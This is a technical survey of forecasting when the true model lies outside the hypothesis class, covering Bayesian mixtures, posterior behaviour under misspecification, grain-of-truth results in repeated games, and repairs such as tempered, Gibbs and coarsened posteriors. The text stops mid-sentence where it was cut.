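# Forecasting with incomplete models: prediction when the true model is not in the hypothesis class

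## What does it mean for the true model to be missing?

Sequential forecasting means assigning probabilities to the next observations in a series, given the earlier ones. The series might be coin flips, share prices, the letters of a text or the moves of an opponent. A *forecaster* is any rule for doing this. Many forecasters begin with a list of candidate descriptions of the source and shift weight among them as data come in, and most theorems about these forecasters assume that one of the descriptions is exactly right. Forecasting with incomplete models is the study of what happens when none of them is. Statisticians, computer scientists and game theorists have all worked on the question, under different names. Some repair the usual Bayesian method, some look for guarantees that hold for any data, and some use models that describe a few features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

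### Forecasters and mixtures

A *complete model* is a single probability measure over whole sequences of observations. It gives a probability to every possible opening stretch of a sequence. The model "fair coin", for example, gives each particular run of n flips the probability 1/2ⁿ. Dividing the probability of a history plus one more observation by the probability of the history alone gives the probability of that next observation. Conversely, multiplying a forecaster's successive probabilities together gives a probability for the whole stretch. Forecasters and sources of data are therefore the same kind of object, as Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*.

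The *hypothesis class* is the set of models a forecaster considers. A *mixture forecaster* gives each complete model in the class a positive *prior* weight, with the weights summing to one, and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose "fair coin" starts with weight 0.9 and "lands heads 90% of the time" with weight 0.1. After ten heads in a row, the biased coin has about 97.5% of the weight, and the mixture puts the chance of an eleventh head at 0.89.

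Laplace's treatment of the sunrise is the classic case. He treated each day as a flip of one coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After k sunrises in n days, his forecast probability of a sunrise the next day was (k+1)/(n+2). If the data come from a coin, this forecast converges to the true bias. But sunrises on different days are plainly not independent, and Ryabko retells the story to point out that forecasters still use obviously wrong models of this kind every day, often because they are easy to work with.

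Comparing forecasts requires a score. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is 0.69 for an outcome given probability 0.5, 0.11 for 0.9, and 4.6 for 0.01. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, gives the standard reason for choosing log loss. It is the only score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome and has its lowest expected value when the forecast is the true distribution. Log losses are also convenient to add, because their total over a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the whole sequence. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. Forecasting the 90% coin as fair adds an expected 0.37 per flip.

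### The dominance inequality

Write ξ for the mixture, μ for any one of its members, w for that member's prior weight and x for any finite sequence. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of those terms is wμ(x). So

ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

and, taking minus the logarithm of both sides,

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The mixture's total log loss exceeds the member's by at most ln(1/w). In the coin example, the mixture's loss over the ten heads is 3.33 and the biased coin's is 1.05. The gap is 2.28, just under the bound of ln 10 = 2.30.

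*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) uses the same short derivation to bound *regret*, the learner's total shortfall against a benchmark, here the best single member of the class in hindsight. The bound does not grow with the length of the series. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 13.8, about the loss from guessing twenty fair coin flips.

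The derivation does not depend on where x came from, which Ryabko warns "may take some time to assimilate". The constant depends only on the prior weight, not on the process behind the data, so the inequality still holds when every model in the class is false.

A mixture that predicts almost as well as its best member can still forecast poorly if all its members do. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a coin that alternates between heads and tails forever. Laplace's rule converges to a probability of one half for heads, which is the best that any model with a fixed probability of heads can do. Its log loss stays at about 0.69 per flip, even though the sequence is easy to predict.

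### What a true hypothesis buys

In the *realizable* setting, the true measure belongs to the hypothesis class. If it also has positive prior weight w, averaging the dominance inequality over data from the truth bounds the total expected KL divergence of the mixture from the truth by ln(1/w), at every horizon. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the average divergence over a thousand observations is at most 0.014 per observation. The mixture's forecasts therefore become nearly as good as the true measure's, rather than only as good as those of the best hypothesis in a poor class.

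David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, known as *merging of opinions*. It requires the truth to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to the forecaster, meaning that any event to which the forecaster gives probability zero also has true probability zero. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this as agreement on "what events are possible". Under this condition, the total variation distance between the forecast and the true conditional distribution goes to zero with true probability one. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities for the same event, where the event may concern the entire future and not just the next observation. A mixture that contains the truth satisfies absolute continuity because the dominance inequality holds for events as well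 as for sequences.

The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the true model and the forecaster assign to the data so far. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the full proof.

1. Under the forecaster's own probabilities this ratio is a martingale: its expected next value is its present value. A non-negative martingale converges, so the ratio settles down.
2. Absolute continuity makes the limit a genuine density, a single factor that converts the forecaster's probabilities for whole infinite sequences into the true ones. It also follows that the limit is positive with true probability one.
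3. The distance between the two views of the future equals the expected remaining movement of the ratio, divided by twice its current value. The movement dies out and the divisor stays away from zero, so the distance vanishes.

Put loosely, if some future event could still separate the two, the ratio would still have somewhere to go.

The theorem requires little else. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) notes that the class can be anything, with no requirement of independence or stationarity. But Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1994 that merging never happens without absolute continuity. No forecaster can therefore merge with every possible coin. Each coin bias puts all its probability on sequences with its own long-run frequency of heads. These sets do not overlap and there are uncountably many of them, so no forecaster can give positive probability to every one. QuantEcon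 simulates two forecasters with opposite continuous priors watching a coin of fixed bias 0.65. Both forecasts of the next flip approach 0.65, and the distance between their views of the future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips. Explaining these results requires a different theorem.

If the goal is only for the average KL divergence to vanish, a missing true model is a problem only when no model in the class comes close to it. For example, a mixture over coins with rational biases meets this goal when the true coin has an irrational bias. Some rational coin lies within any chosen distance of the true one, and by the dominance inequality, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that coin's by at most a constant.

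### Degrees of missing

In the *unrealizable* setting, the true measure is not in the class, and in the strictest version it may be anything. No forecaster is then guaranteed a small loss. For any forecaster of binary data, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the outcome to which it assigns the lower probability (either one, in a tie), and its loss on that sequence is at least ln 2 at every step. Guarantees in this setting therefore have to be relative to a benchmark, usually the best member of the class.

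*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (Ryabko, 2010) describes a case between these two settings, using Markov chains (processes in which the next observation depends only on the current state) as the example. Someone may know that the source is a Markov chain, may think only that some Markov chain would forecast it well even if the source is not one, or may know nothing about the source and want to do at least as well as the best Markov forecaster. Ryabko proves that these three problems are the same when forecasts are judged by total variation, but progressively harder when they are judged by average KL divergence.

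*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) offers a different compromise, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the source and leave the rest open. Formally, a hypothesis is a convex set of measures instead of a single one. Suppose each bit in an odd position repeats the bit before it, while the bits in even positions follow no pattern anyone could model. A hypothesis can specify the repetition and leave the even bits open. Kosoy calls the setting "partially realizable", meaning that some hypothesis in the class is true of the source, but an adversary may choose whatever that hypothesis does not determine.

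Statisticians describe these cases with terms from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) defines a problem as *M-closed* if one of the listed models is the true one, which is the realizable setting. A problem is *M-complete* if the true model exists outside the list and the analyst can write down a fuller model that stands in for it. For example, an engineer might trust a detailed simulation but find it too slow to run every day, and so forecast with a few simple formulas and occasionally check them against the simulation. A problem is *M-open* if the truth is outside the list and nobody can write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power.

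The term "M-open" is not used consistently. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) calls a problem M-complete if the analyst has formulated an acceptable model of their beliefs and M-open if not, but it also describes M-open problems as having no true model at all. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* applies the term to any use of Bayes' rule with a model known to be *misspecified*, meaning that the model class does not contain the truth. The practical difference for forecasting is that in an M-open problem the candidate models can be checked only against the data, because there is no better model to compare them with.

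### Why the truth is usually missing

One reason the true model may be missing is limited computation. A mixture forecaster must run its hypotheses to average them, so it takes more computation than any one of them. Kosoy concludes that the realizable setting requires a world simpler than its observer. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every hypothesis they can work with has low complexity and they give probability one to the class.

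The dominance inequality gives a short proof of this. For any mixture forecaster that a computer can run, a program can generate the contrary sequence described above by running the forecaster and picking the less likely bit at each step. This takes little more computation than the forecaster itself. If the program were among the forecaster's hypotheses with weight w, the mixture's total loss on the sequence could never exceed ln(1/w), because the program gives its own sequence probability one. But the forecaster loses at least ln 2 at every step, so its total loss must eventually exceed that bound. For a weight of one in a million, this happens by the twentieth bit. The program is therefore not in the class, and enlarging the class doesn't help, because a larger class makes a new forecaster with a new contrary sequence. The mixture over *all* computable measures, which the mathematician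 Ray Solomonoff proposed, is an exception only because no computer can run it.

Few natural processes systematically contradict a forecaster, but other forecasters may well try to, or may at least respond to what they expect it to do. When they do, the world contains something about as complex as the forecaster itself.

### The grain of truth

Game theorists met this difficulty in repeated games. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who each hold beliefs about the other's strategy, update them by Bayes' rule and play a best response. Kalai and Lehrer showed that both players come to predict the play accurately if each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. This is merging of opinions, with the opponent as the source of data. Under the same condition,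 the players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

But the opponent also chooses a best response to its own beliefs. For the argument to cover both players, the class of strategies they consider must contain the best responses to beliefs over that class.

A small class of strategies can contain a best response to every prior over its members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting in any single round, but both players do better from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Suppose the class contains, for each t, the strategy "cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect ever after", together with the one that never defects first. Whatever prior a player holds over these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and to defect from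 then on, which is also a strategy in the class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) reports that the property fails when the class is enlarged to include Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. It could fail when a player has defected and met retaliation. Cooperating once might then be worthwhile, in case the opponent is playing Tit for Tat and will cooperate again, but no strategy in the enlarged class cooperates immediately after the opponent defects.

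Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players who optimize against suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that their opponent was certain they would not play. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) describes a feedback loop in which a prediction changes the predictor's behavior, the opponent notices and adjusts, and the prediction fails. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, conclude that if the strategy that learns to do well against everything in a class lies outside that class, then at least one of two players faces an unrealizable problem.

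Researchers disagree about whether the problem has been solved. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles (idealized devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device) to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses too. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the search for a general and natural class open. The strategies in the construction are limit-computable, which means that a program can converge to them but cannot compute how close it is. Any approximation that actually runs is an ordinary program, so it has its own contrary sequence.

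### Must a learner be able to simulate the truth?

A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that the difficulty of computing hypotheses matters this much. Suppose a hidden function assigns a whole number to each graph (a network of points and links). The learner knows that the function gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner presumably cannot simulate either hypothesis on large graphs. But if the learner can choose which graph to ask about, it can tell the two functions apart with one query, because for a graph of n points that are all linked to each other, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The commenter argued that learning must be hard because of some property of the class as a whole, not because its individual members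 are hard to compute.

The example is sound, but it concerns identifying the right hypothesis, and a forecaster must also use that hypothesis to predict. Even after the learner knows which function is correct, it cannot work out the label of the next large graph.

In the same thread, Kosoy grants the point but calls it "mostly immaterial", because classes that are feasible to learn but contain hypotheses that take too much computation to evaluate are rare outside contrived examples. For realizability to hold in practice, a class would have to be one that people can specify, be feasible to learn, and include an exact description of the real universe. People build learning algorithms to find out things they mostly do not know, so the class has to be broad and mostly uninformative. Kosoy thinks it extremely implausible that such a class meets all three conditions. This is a judgment about the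 classes that people can write down, not a theorem. The graph example does not count against it, because someone had already narrowed the truth to two candidates before the learning began.

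## What does a Bayesian forecaster do when every hypothesis is wrong?

The dominance inequality implies that a mixture's total log loss stays close to that of its best member, even when every member is false. It does not determine which hypotheses end up with most of the weight, or whether the forecaster's confidence in them is justified.

### Where the weight goes

The *posterior* is the set of weights on the models after the data have come in. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, nearly all the weight ends up in the long run on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, even if none of the models is correct.

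The reason is easiest to see with two models, A and B, and independent observations from one fixed source. Each observation multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assigned to it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a running sum, and by the law of large numbers its average growth per observation approaches B's KL divergence from the truth minus A's. If A is closer by 0.01 per observation, after 2,000 observations the odds have typically moved in A's favor by a factor of around e²⁰, or nearly half a billion.

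"Closest" here means closest by log loss, which may not be the measure a forecast's user would choose. Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time and the only hypotheses are "never heads" and "fair coin". The first head eliminates "never heads", and the forecaster then puts the chance of heads at one half, although "never heads" would have been right 99% of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* describes the same sensitivity in continuous models. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to an outcome approaches zero, so removing one outlier or slightly changing a model's tails can change the answer greatly.

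### Two equally wrong coins

Several models may tie for closest to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/4 or that it is 3/4, and gives them equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 3/4 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk with steps of ln 3, or about 1.10.

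After n flips, the gap between heads and tails is typically around √n, so the odds are roughly 3 to the power √n. After 100 flips, there is a 62% chance that one of the two coins has more than 99% of the weight. After 10,000 flips, the chance is 96%. But with probability one, the gap also returns to zero infinitely often, so the forecaster never stops swinging between near-certainty about one coin and near-certainty about the other. Berk had already given an example of a posterior that never converges, and *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) calls the case of a fair coin and two equally wrong models "Berk's paradox".

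Each hypothesis loses an average of 0.837 nats per flip (nats are the units of log loss when the logarithm is natural), 0.144 more than the true model. The forecaster starts with the correct forecast of one half because it gives equal weight to 1/4 and 3/4. It returns to that forecast whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens about 80 times on average in the first 10,000 flips, but then moves away from it again.

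*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the data do not keep the weights stable. The posterior weights minimize the sum of the individual models' average log loss and a penalty, proportional to 1/n, for moving away from the prior. The first term is the average of the models' losses, not the loss of their averaged forecast. In the coin example, every choice of weights gives the same expected average loss, 0.837, so nothing keeps the weights equal once the penalty has faded. A unique choice of weights minimizes the expected loss of the averaged forecast, at 0.693, but Bayes' rule does not minimize that loss.

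When one model is closer to the truth than the other, its posterior probability approaches 1, but more slowly than a true model's would. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, make this point with a similar pair of coins. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the 3/4 coin is closer, but after 50 flips there is still about a 10% chance that heads do not outnumber tails, in which case the 3/4 coin is not the more probable hypothesis. If the true probability were 3/4, that chance would be about 1 in 8,000. With only two hypotheses, the slower convergence just causes a delay, but with a great many, it gives some bad hypothesis a much better chance of having the highest posterior probability by luck.

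### Laplace's rule on three sequences

Laplace's rule is a Bayesian forecaster with every coin bias as a hypothesis, and its forecast is roughly the share of heads so far. On any sequence, its total log loss after n flips exceeds that of the best fixed bias in hindsight by at most ln(n+1), which is about 6.9 for 1,023 flips. This bound is more useful on some sequences than on others, and Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares three.

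The first two cases are the biased coin, where one hypothesis is true, and strict alternation, where the forecast settles at one half. That forecast misses the pattern, but it is stable and gives the right number of heads to expect in the next thousand flips. Such a wrong model may be tolerable, depending on what the forecast is for.

The third sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. By the end of a long block of heads, about two thirds of all flips have been heads, so the forecast probability of heads is near 2/3 just as a longer block of tails begins. By the end of that block it is near 1/3, and it keeps moving between these values without settling. For roughly the first third of every block, Laplace's rule favors the outcome that isn't happening, and these stretches keep doubling in length.

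Berk's result does not cover this case, because there is no fixed distribution for a model to be closest to. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) treats a related problem, in which a learner's actions affect the data and the frequencies of those actions may never settle. The posterior then concentrates on models that are close to the best for the action frequencies so far, and those models can keep changing as the frequencies do. Laplace's rule similarly follows the running frequency of heads.

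By log loss, the doubling blocks are not the worst case for Laplace's rule. After 1,023 flips, the rule has lost about 654 on the blocks and 712 on strict alternation. The best fixed bias also does slightly better on the blocks than on alternation, and the rule stays close to it on both sequences. But the best fixed bias is a weak benchmark. A forecaster that always gave 99% to a repeat of the previous outcome would have lost about 52 on the blocks.

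### False confidence

Even when the posterior settles in a sensible place, it can be much too narrow. Suppose a forecaster estimates a parameter such as a mean and reports an interval containing 95% of the posterior weight. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* justifies treating this as an ordinary confidence interval. With plenty of data, the posterior is approximately normal, centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability), and its spread matches how much that estimate varies from sample to sample. About 95% of such intervals therefore contain the true value.

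Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when the model is wrong, the posterior is still approximately normal and still concentrates around the parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence. But its width depends on how sharply the KL divergence rises around that value, while the actual variation of the estimate also depends on how noisy the real data are. The width and the variation agree when the model is correct, but generally differ when it is wrong.

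Their example is a model in which observations are normal with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. Suppose the true variance is 4. The forecaster's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean. But the sample mean has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the interval extends less than one standard deviation each way and contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the interval and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. As the true variance grows, the coverage falls toward zero. If the true variance is below 1, the interval is wider than it needs to be.

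The same mistake affects forecasts of the data. Even when the forecaster knows the mean almost exactly, its 95% interval for the next observation is about half as wide as it should be, so it too contains the outcome about 67% of the time.

McLatchie and colleagues contrast this with how scientists react to an anomaly. In the Hubble tension, measurements of the universe's expansion rate contradict the prediction of the standard cosmological model. More measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists surer of the prediction. But a Bayesian posterior within a wrong model class still narrows, because it expresses uncertainty only about which member of the class fits best, and more data reduce that uncertainty.

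### Good log loss, bad predictions

When the class is infinite, the weight may never reach the closest model. Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which this happens in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (versions from 2004 and 2007). The task is to guess a binary label from an infinite list of binary features, and each classifier outputs its own feature as the guess. Suppose one good classifier is wrong at random on 20% of examples. The others are always right on "easy" examples, but each guesses independently at random on "hard" ones. If 70% of examples are hard, each of these bad classifiers is wrong 35% of the time.

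To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster has to turn classifiers into probability models. It does so in a standard way, by assuming that each classifier errs at some constant rate whatever the input. This is false here, because the features reveal which examples are easy. The consequences can be worked out in a few steps:

1. After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard. A given bad classifier has guessed all of them correctly with probability 2 to the power −0.7m.
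2. There are infinitely many bad classifiers, so some of them have perfect records. The earliest in the list is typically around position 2 to the power 0.7m.
3. The prior weight of a classifier is roughly one over its position, so this one starts with a handicap of about 0.7m × ln 2 = 0.485m in log-odds. The good classifier has almost no handicap, but its errors have cost it about 0.500m.
4. The lucky classifier is therefore ahead, by a factor that grows exponentially with m.

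With more data, the lucky classifier eventually makes mistakes, but by then others further down the list have perfect records. With probability approaching one, the forecaster's error rate stays near 35% or above, although a classifier with a 20% error rate was available from the start. Grünwald and Langford proved that when the best classifier's error rate is 20%, the gap between the forecaster's error rate and that 20% can come arbitrarily close to 16 percentage points. They also proved an upper limit on the forecaster's long-run average error rate. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, for instance, that average cannot stay above about 29%.

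All of this is consistent with the dominance inequality. A forecast that gives the correct label probability 1 on easy examples and 1/2 on hard ones has a log loss of 0.485 per example, slightly less than the good classifier's 0.500, but its predicted label is still wrong 35% of the time.

The construction is artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same effect in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. In their simulations, four inputs mattered, each with a weight of 0.1, and the forecaster averaged over models with up to 50 inputs. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance at every data point. This was true in the control condition, where the variance was 1/40. In the other condition, each data point had a 50% chance of being zero in every input and in the output, and was otherwise an ordinary point with noise of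 variance 1/20. The best model in the class was the same in both conditions.

Standard Bayesian averaging did very well in the control condition. With the zeros mixed in, its average squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best model, and it put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs. It was also overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but later with a limit of 100 inputs than with a limit of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, though the simulations cannot prove this.

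The result is surprising because half the data lay exactly on the correct line. It also seems to contradict the guarantee on log loss. For any single regression model with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

(expected squared error) / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²),

so a single model with nearly the best log loss must also have nearly the best squared error. But the forecaster uses a mixture, and a mixture of these models need not resemble any one of them.

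In the simulations, the overcomplicated models made similar predictions at the zero points and different ones elsewhere. Their mixture therefore had very low variance at the zeros, where its predictions were right. For example, suppose a mixture forecasts with variance 0.005 at the zeros and 0.025 elsewhere, while the best single model uses 0.025 throughout. The mixture's log loss is then 0.80 lower at each zero. Suppose also that its squared error at the other points is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the single model. This makes its log loss 0.60 higher at each of those points. Half the points are zeros, so the mixture's average log loss is 0.10 lower per point, even though it predicts the output less accurately.

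Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because log loss also measures how far a forecaster could compress the data. It would almost never happen to a forecaster whose beliefs were correct. If the data came from a model drawn from the prior, the mixture would beat that model by K nats or more with probability at most e to the power −K. In one simulation, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single model after about 90 observations, a lead that had a probability below one in ten trillion under the forecaster's own beliefs.

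It is unclear how often this happens outside simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and leave real data to further study. The effect was weaker when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero, and one alternative prior avoided it until they added more easy points. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, largely fixed the problem. The problem also cannot arise in this form if the class already contains every mixture of its members. For the two coins, including every bias between 1/4 and 3/4 would be enough. For regression, the class would need noise distributions built from any number of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. A forecaster who cares only about log loss has no reason to change anything, since standard Bayesian averaging did well by that measure throughout.

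### Is some mixture always good enough?

For log loss in the realizable setting, a suitable prior always exists, even for very large classes. Ryabko proves that for any class of measures and any forecaster, some mixture of countably many members of the class predicts nearly as well as that forecaster, whichever member generates the data. After n observations, the mixture's total expected log loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most 8 log n plus a term of order log log n, so any excess per observation vanishes as n grows. The theorem does not provide a way to find this mixture.

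*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) shows that some Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest possible worst-case average loss in the long run, even when that loss is above zero. Earlier proofs applied only when the loss was zero, so this result also covers classes too rich for any forecaster to learn completely.

In the unrealizable setting, every Bayesian forecaster can fail even when some other forecaster succeeds. Ryabko constructs a class for which some forecaster has vanishing average regret against the best member, whatever the source. Yet every Bayesian forecaster with a prior on that class has average regret that stays above a fixed positive constant on some source.

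The class consists of one expert for each binary sequence in which the frequency of 1s approaches some value p, say 10%. Each expert forecasts a 1 with probability 10% as long as the data match its sequence. After the first mismatch, it forecasts the symbol 2 forever. On its own sequence, each expert therefore loses about 0.325 per observation, the same as someone who knows only the frequency of 1s.

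A mixture of these experts loses twice as much. There are roughly e^(0.325n) typical openings of length n, so the experts that still match the data hold, on average, only about e^(-0.325n) of the prior weight. The mixture loses 0.325 per observation because the surviving experts forecast like a biased coin, and another 0.325 because they had so little of the prior weight. A forecaster that ignored the experts and always gave 1s a probability of 10% would lose only 0.325. Adding small shares of two other simple forecasters extends this guarantee to every other source. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the experts also fail in this example, because the only way to do well is to disregard them.

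A class like this must be uncountable, because a forecaster can give every member of a countable class positive weight, and the dominance inequality then bounds its regret against each one. Ryabko extends the guarantee of vanishing average regret to uncountable classes that a countable subset approximates closely enough on every sequence, such as coins with any bias between 1% and 99%. There are only countably many programs, so the failure cannot last forever against any expert that a program could implement. But the bound is ln(1/w), where w is the expert's prior weight, and when w is tiny this may be more than the forecaster could lose over the whole length of the data.

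Ryabko concludes that it is better to enlarge the class until it contains the truth, even if no forecaster can then achieve a small loss, than to use a smaller class as a benchmark. A forecaster with limited computing power may be unable to enlarge the class that far, but sometimes the class doesn't need to contain the truth. If some member of the class, true or not, forecasts the source with an average error that goes to zero, then so does a suitable mixture over the class. Ryabko's theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the forecaster can't use it to work out how long this will take.

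## Can wrong models be reweighted or combined into a better forecast?

Statisticians have proposed several ways to get better forecasts from wrong models. They are easiest to compare if we write Bayes' rule as an optimization problem, because each proposal changes a different part of that problem.

Let L_k be model k's total log loss on the data so far, w_k its prior weight, and q_k any weights that sum to one. The posterior weights are the q that minimize

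Σ q_k L_k + Σ q_k ln(q_k / w_k),

where both sums run over the models. The first sum is the average of the models' losses, and the second, the penalty for moving away from the prior, is a KL divergence.

For any q, this total equals the mixture forecaster's log loss plus the KL divergence of q from the posterior. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is the posterior, so the posterior minimizes the total.

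This problem does not require a true model, so *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* offers it as a justification for using Bayes' rule with a wrong model, if the user accepts log loss as the measure of fit and KL divergence as the penalty. Otherwise, the user can choose another loss or change how much weight the data get relative to the prior. A larger change is to score the models' averaged forecast instead of averaging their separate losses.

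### Slower learning

The simplest repair multiplies the models' losses by a *learning rate* η, usually between 0 and 1. The best weights are then proportional to

w_k × (probability that model k gave to the data)^η.

A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a rate of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Statisticians call the result a *tempered posterior*.

Tempering slows the swings in the weights but doesn't stop them. In the fair-coin example, with 1/4 and 3/4 as the only hypotheses about the probability of heads, each flip now moves the log-odds by η ln 3 instead of ln 3. With η = 0.1, the chance that one hypothesis has more than 99% of the weight after 100 flips falls from 62% to less than one in 10,000. After 10,000 flips, however, that chance is 68%, compared with 96% under Bayes' rule.

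Tempering can also correct some overconfidence. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. A learning rate of 1/4 gives the interval for the mean the right width. This barely improves forecasts of the next observation, because every model in the class still assumes a variance of 1. When a model has several parameters, a single learning rate generally cannot correct the intervals for all of them.

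The best rate depends on the unknown source. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it from the data with a method called *SafeBayes*:

1. List some candidate rates, starting at 1 and shrinking by a constant factor.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. Then record the average log loss of the individual models on the new observation, weighted by that posterior.
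3. Choose the rate with the lowest total.

A more conventional Bayesian would record the log loss of the averaged forecast in step 2. In their regression experiments, using that loss tends to select a rate close to 1, because the averaged forecast can have a very low log loss even when the individual models are poor, an effect called hypercompression. SafeBayes instead records the average of the models' losses, which is never below the loss of their averaged forecast and is much higher when the posterior is spread over models that disagree. It therefore avoids rates that produce such posteriors.

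In one version of the regression problem in which half the points are zeros, with 100 data points and polynomials of degree up to 50, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well, while standard Bayes overfitted. Across the experiments with wrong models, SafeBayes had clearly lower squared error than standard Bayes, and it did hardly any worse when the model was correct.

SafeBayes does not help with the two coins. Both hypotheses have an expected loss of 0.837 on every flip, so every learning rate has the same expected total loss, and which one SafeBayes picks depends on chance.

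### Other losses

A *Gibbs posterior* replaces log loss with a loss that suits the user's purpose. The weights are proportional to

w_k × exp(−η × total loss of model k).

This can reverse the result for the coin that lands heads 1% of the time, where the hypotheses are "never heads" and "fair coin". Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the forecast probability of heads and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). After 100 flips with one head, "never heads" has a total loss of 1 and "fair coin" has a total loss of 25. With η = 1, the data multiply the weight of "never heads" relative to "fair coin" by e²⁴, whereas under Bayes' rule the single head eliminated "never heads".

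The learning rate η matters even more for losses other than log loss. Doubling a loss leaves the best model unchanged but squares the factor by which the data favor it. Log loss has a natural scale because probabilities must sum to one, but other losses don't, so *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* stresses that their scale needs calibrating. One common method is to choose η so that the posterior's intervals would have the right coverage in repeated samples.

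Squared loss does not break the tie between the 1/4 and 3/4 coins. The log-odds still follow a random walk, with steps of η/2.

Using a Gibbs posterior is still a search for one best model. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, illustrate the problem by fitting a straight line to noisy data from a sine curve. As the number of observations rises from 15 to 250, the standard posterior narrows around a line that is wrong nearly everywhere. They point out that changing the loss or the learning rate does not necessarily prevent this. A different loss may select a different line, but the posterior can still narrow around it.

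### Coarsened posteriors

In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) treat the data as a slightly corrupted version of data that would have fitted the model. They therefore condition on the model producing data whose frequencies are close to the observed ones, as measured by KL divergence, rather than on it producing exactly the observed data. Because the analyst rarely knows how much corruption to allow, they make the closeness threshold random, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

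The resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a tempered posterior with a learning rate that falls as data accumulate:

η = 1 / (1 + n/α).

With this rate, the forecaster treats n observations as a sample of size nα/(n+α), which never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson demonstrate the method by testing whether a coin is fair. The alternative is an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and the two hypotheses start with equal probability. The analyst wants to tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the frequency of heads, which corresponds to α = 1,250. Suppose data corruption makes a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time. After 100,000 flips with exactly that frequency, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior probability stays near 96%. If the frequency is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened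 probability falls below 1%.

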